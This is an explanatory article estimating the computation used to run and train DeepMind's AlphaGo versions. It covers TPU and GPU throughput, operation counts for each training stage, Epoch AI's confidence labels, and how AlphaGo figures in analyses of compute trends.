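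Google measured the TPU at 86 TOPS on this network, which works out to about 15,000 evaluations per second for one chip and 700,000 for 48. The chip's internal counters indicate a lower figure of about 72 TOPS, or 12,500 evaluations per second per chip.

Neither speed includes the time the host server and the chip spent exchanging data, which came to 51% of the TPU's running time on CNN0. Batch size matters even more, because if AlphaGo had sent positions to the TPU one at a time, the chip would have had to load all 8 megabytes of weights for each one, at 34 gigabytes per second.

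| Calculated from Google's measurements | Evaluations per second, one TPU | 48 TPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Batches of eight, chip only | 14,900 | 715,000 |
| Batches of eight, with data exchange added | 9,900 | 473,000 |
| One position at a time, chip only | 4,250 | 204,000 |

DeepMind's own figure for AlphaGo is much lower, at 60,000 positions per second. It most likely describes the version that beat Fan Hui. That version's policy network took three milliseconds per position, so 176 GPUs could evaluate about 59,000 positions per second. Silver and colleagues also wrote in January 2016 that AlphaGo had evaluated thousands of times fewer positions against Fan Hui than IBM's Deep Blue did in its chess match against Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions per second, which is about 3,300 times 60,000 but less than 300 times 700,000, so the lower figure fits that comparison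 better.

If the figure does describe AlphaGo Lee, its TPUs were idle most of the time. This is possible because the CPUs had to grow the search tree, run the playouts and send data to the TPUs. In Google's tests, a server running CNN0 on four busy TPUs used 69% of its own full power, without running any playouts.

CNN0 may not be the network AlphaGo used in Seoul. It has 16 layers, while DeepMind describes AlphaGo Lee's two networks as having 12 convolutional layers each. Google may have tested a later or experimental version. The difference hardly affects the estimates, because if AlphaGo Lee's filters were the same size as AlphaGo Fan's, each network had about 6.8 million weights and needed 4.9 billion operations per evaluation, 15% fewer than CNN0.

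The measured speed also sets a ceiling on the computation in one game:

48 chips × 86 trillion operations per second × 7,200 seconds ≈ 3 × 10¹⁹ operations.

This ceiling covers only AlphaGo's own two hours. The program that beat Fan Hui also searched while its opponent was thinking, and if AlphaGo Lee did the same, the ceiling would roughly double. If AlphaGo evaluated 60,000 positions per second, once each, two hours would take only 2.5 × 10¹⁸ operations.

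### How did the TPU compare with a GPU on Go?

On CNN0, one TPU was 25.4 times as fast as one K80 chip, including the data exchange. At that ratio, 48 TPUs were as fast as about 1,200 K80 chips, or seven times AlphaGo Fan's 176 GPUs if those were K80s. The sevenfold estimate is a better guide than the ninefold gap in peak speed because it comes from running a Go network. AlphaGo Lee's larger networks used up part of the gain, so it made about four times as many evaluations per second as AlphaGo Fan.

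TPUs had a larger advantage over ordinary processors. Adding four TPUs to a Haswell server made it 80 times as fast on CNN0 and raised its power use by less than 20%.

### What did it take to train AlphaGo Fan?

Computation done in training reduced the amount AlphaGo needed during play. One evaluation by the value network was nearly as accurate as the average result of 100 games that the stronger policy network played out from the same position, and it took 15,000 times less computation. But the value network first had to learn from 30 million such games.

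DeepMind trained the networks in three stages, each on 50 GPUs. The policy network first learned to predict human moves, then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself. Finally, the value network learned to predict who would win. DeepMind later reported longer training times for the first two stages than it had in the January 2016 paper, without explaining the difference.

| Stage | Time in the 2016 paper | DeepMind's later figure | Operations, calculated from network size |
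|---|---|---|---|
| Policy network, human games | About 3 weeks | 4 weeks | 4.6 × 10¹⁹ |
| Policy network, self-play | 1 day | 1 week | About 0.2 × 10¹⁹ |
| Value network | 1 week | 1 week | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ |
| Total | 29 days | 6 weeks | 6 × 10¹⁹ |

One of two ways to estimate the total is from the hardware. If the GPUs were K80 chips with a peak of 2.8 trillion operations per second each, 50 of them could perform 5 × 10²⁰ operations in six weeks at full speed, or 1.7 × 10²⁰ at a third of that speed.

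The other way is to count the arithmetic, which gives the last column of the table. AlphaGo Fan's policy network needed about 2.8 billion operations to evaluate a position. Learning from a position takes about three times as much, because the program also has to work out how to correct each weight. In the first stage, DeepMind ran 340 million training steps of 16 positions each:

340,000,000 × 16 × 3 × 2.8 billion ≈ 4.6 × 10¹⁹ operations.

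*Estimation*, which explains how the research institute Epoch AI compiles its database of AI models, recommends counting operations when a developer has published enough detail, because hardware estimates depend on guesses about how heavily the chips were used. By that standard, 6 × 10¹⁹ is the better figure for AlphaGo Fan. It implies that the GPUs ran at about 17% of their peak over the 29 days reported in the 2016 paper, below the 30–50% that Epoch AI considers typical of large training runs. A low rate is plausible because batches of 16 positions spread over 50 GPUs leave each chip with little work at a time.

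Both totals leave something out:

- **Self-play games for the value network.** At 150 moves each, 30 million games would need another 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, about as much as training the value network on them.
- **Repeated stages.** The 2016 paper mentions a second pass through the self-play stage, and the published times may cover only one.
- **Experiments.** DeepMind also trained networks of other sizes and with other inputs, and presumably some that it never reported.

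### Why is AlphaGo Lee the hardest to estimate?

DeepMind said it trained AlphaGo Lee over several months. It didn't say which chips it used, how many, or how much of that time they were running.

The largest unknown is the computation used in the repeated rounds of self-play, in which the program searched before each move instead of running the policy network once. DeepMind published neither the number of games nor the length of the searches. If one round again took 30 million games of 150 moves, it would need about 2 × 10²⁰ operations with ten evaluations per move, or 2 × 10²² with 1,000.

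*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) compiles training compute estimates for 123 notable systems. Its dataset lists 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP for AlphaGo Lee, which falls within the range above. However, the entry cites DeepMind's January 2016 paper, which came out before the match and describes AlphaGo Fan, so the figure is best read as a guess at the order of magnitude.

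Epoch AI uses three confidence labels for its estimates. "Confident" means the true value is probably within a factor of three of the estimate, "likely" within a factor of ten, and "speculative" within a factor of 31. Estimates are usually speculative when the developer published neither the hardware nor the training time, and the estimate for AlphaGo Lee is in this group.

### AlphaGo Zero is a different case

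*Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) describes a dataset of 81 models, "from AlphaGo to Gemini", that each took more than 10²³ FLOP to train. By the estimates above, AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Lee are well below that threshold, and only the two 2017 versions, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, plausibly pass it.

| Version | Dataset of Sevilla and colleagues (FLOP) | Other estimates (FLOP) |
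|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 0.6 × 10²⁰ by counting; 2–5 × 10²⁰ from GPU time |
| AlphaGo Lee | 1.9 × 10²¹ | No reliable basis |
| AlphaGo Master | 1.5 × 10²³ | 2.0 × 10²³ |
| AlphaGo Zero | 3.4 × 10²³ | 2.4–3.2 × 10²³ by counting |

AlphaGo Zero's total is so high because it searched before every move of its training games. In the longer of its two training runs, it played 29 million games in 40 days, with 1,600 simulations per move. Its network had about 47 million weights and needed 34 billion operations per evaluation. The games therefore took 2.4 × 10²³ operations if they averaged 150 moves, or 3.2 × 10²³ if they averaged 200.

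Adjusting AlphaGo Zero's weights took about 6.5 × 10²⁰ operations, less than 1% of the training total. Silver and colleagues report that this part ran on 64 GPU workers and 19 CPU servers. Nearly all the rest was inference, so a chip that could not adjust weights could still perform most of the training computation. Many of these inference operations may therefore have been on 8-bit integers. Epoch AI counts integer operations as FLOP without adjusting for their lower precision.

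In the shorter run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days, spending about 0.4 seconds on each move. At 150 moves per game, more than 1,100 searches had to run at once. If each used four TPUs, as AlphaGo Zero did in its matches, DeepMind needed about 4,500 of them. *ELF OpenGo* (2019), which describes an open-source program of the same kind, likewise states that such a run takes days of training on thousands of TPUs.

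The figure for AlphaGo Master is much less well supported. An online table, *Compute-intensive models*, lists it as 2.0 × 10²³ FLOP, labeled a guess. The guess is based on AlphaGo Zero reaching Master's Elo rating after 25 to 30 of its 40 days of training, which suggests that Master probably needed a similar share of Zero's computation. But Master started from human games, which could have shortened its training. The table's note also cites the two programs' similar power use, but DeepMind's published power figures are for playing, not training.

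### Did AlphaGo start a new trend?

These estimates have influenced accounts of how quickly the computation used to train AI has grown. In 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI looked at 15 systems and found that training computation had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Alex Lyzhov later added newer systems and argued that growth had stalled soon after they published, since the largest model of 2020, OpenAI's language model GPT-3, had needed only 1.5 times as much computation as AlphaGo Zero. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, so this comparison implies about 2.1 × 10²³ for AlphaGo Zero.

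Sevilla and colleagues tried to reconcile the two findings by separating the data into two trends. In their account, the computation used to train most systems doubled about every six months from 2010 to 2022. A separate trend of large-scale models began with AlphaGo in late 2015, at about a hundred times the computation of other systems, and doubled about every ten months. They attribute the jump to the larger budgets of big companies.

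The researchers first picked the members of the large-scale group by intuition, then justified the choice with a statistical threshold. They acknowledge this weak point and say they are not confident in the distinction.

In the dataset, AlphaGo Master used 22 times as much computation as any earlier system. AlphaGo Zero used twice as much as Master, and no system exceeded it for almost four years. To test the common objection that a few DeepMind systems account for much of the pattern, the researchers removed both programs from their analysis of record-setting systems, and the remaining points fitted a straight trend much better. Removing them from the full large-scale group made the data less noisy but hardly changed the typical growth rate. The two programs therefore look like outliers, but the slower growth among large models doesn't depend on them.

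The starting point is also uncertain. If AlphaGo Fan used 3.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, that is about 15 times as much as Deep Speech 2, a speech-recognition system that the Chinese company Baidu published two months later. If it used 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, that is only a little over twice as much. AlphaGo Fan would still be large for 2015, but it would be a much less obvious break with earlier systems.

Training totals also depend on whether they include the computation used to produce the data. GPT-3 learned from text written by people, so its total includes none, but AlphaGo Zero had to generate its own games, which account for almost all of its total. Including or omitting this computation can change an estimate several hundredfold. For AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, the 2022 dataset gives 3.7 × 10²² FLOP, while Epoch AI has also listed 1.1 × 10²⁰. The first figure is about 340 times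 the second, which is close to the ratio between self-play and weight updates for AlphaGo Zero, so the lower figure probably leaves out the self-play games.

### What does a strong Go program cost now?

KataGo, an open-source program first released in 2019, reportedly needed about one-fiftieth as much computation to learn Go from scratch as earlier AlphaZero-style programs. On a single computer with three or four powerful GPUs, it can go from random moves to the level of a strong amateur in a few days, though matching AlphaGo would take longer.
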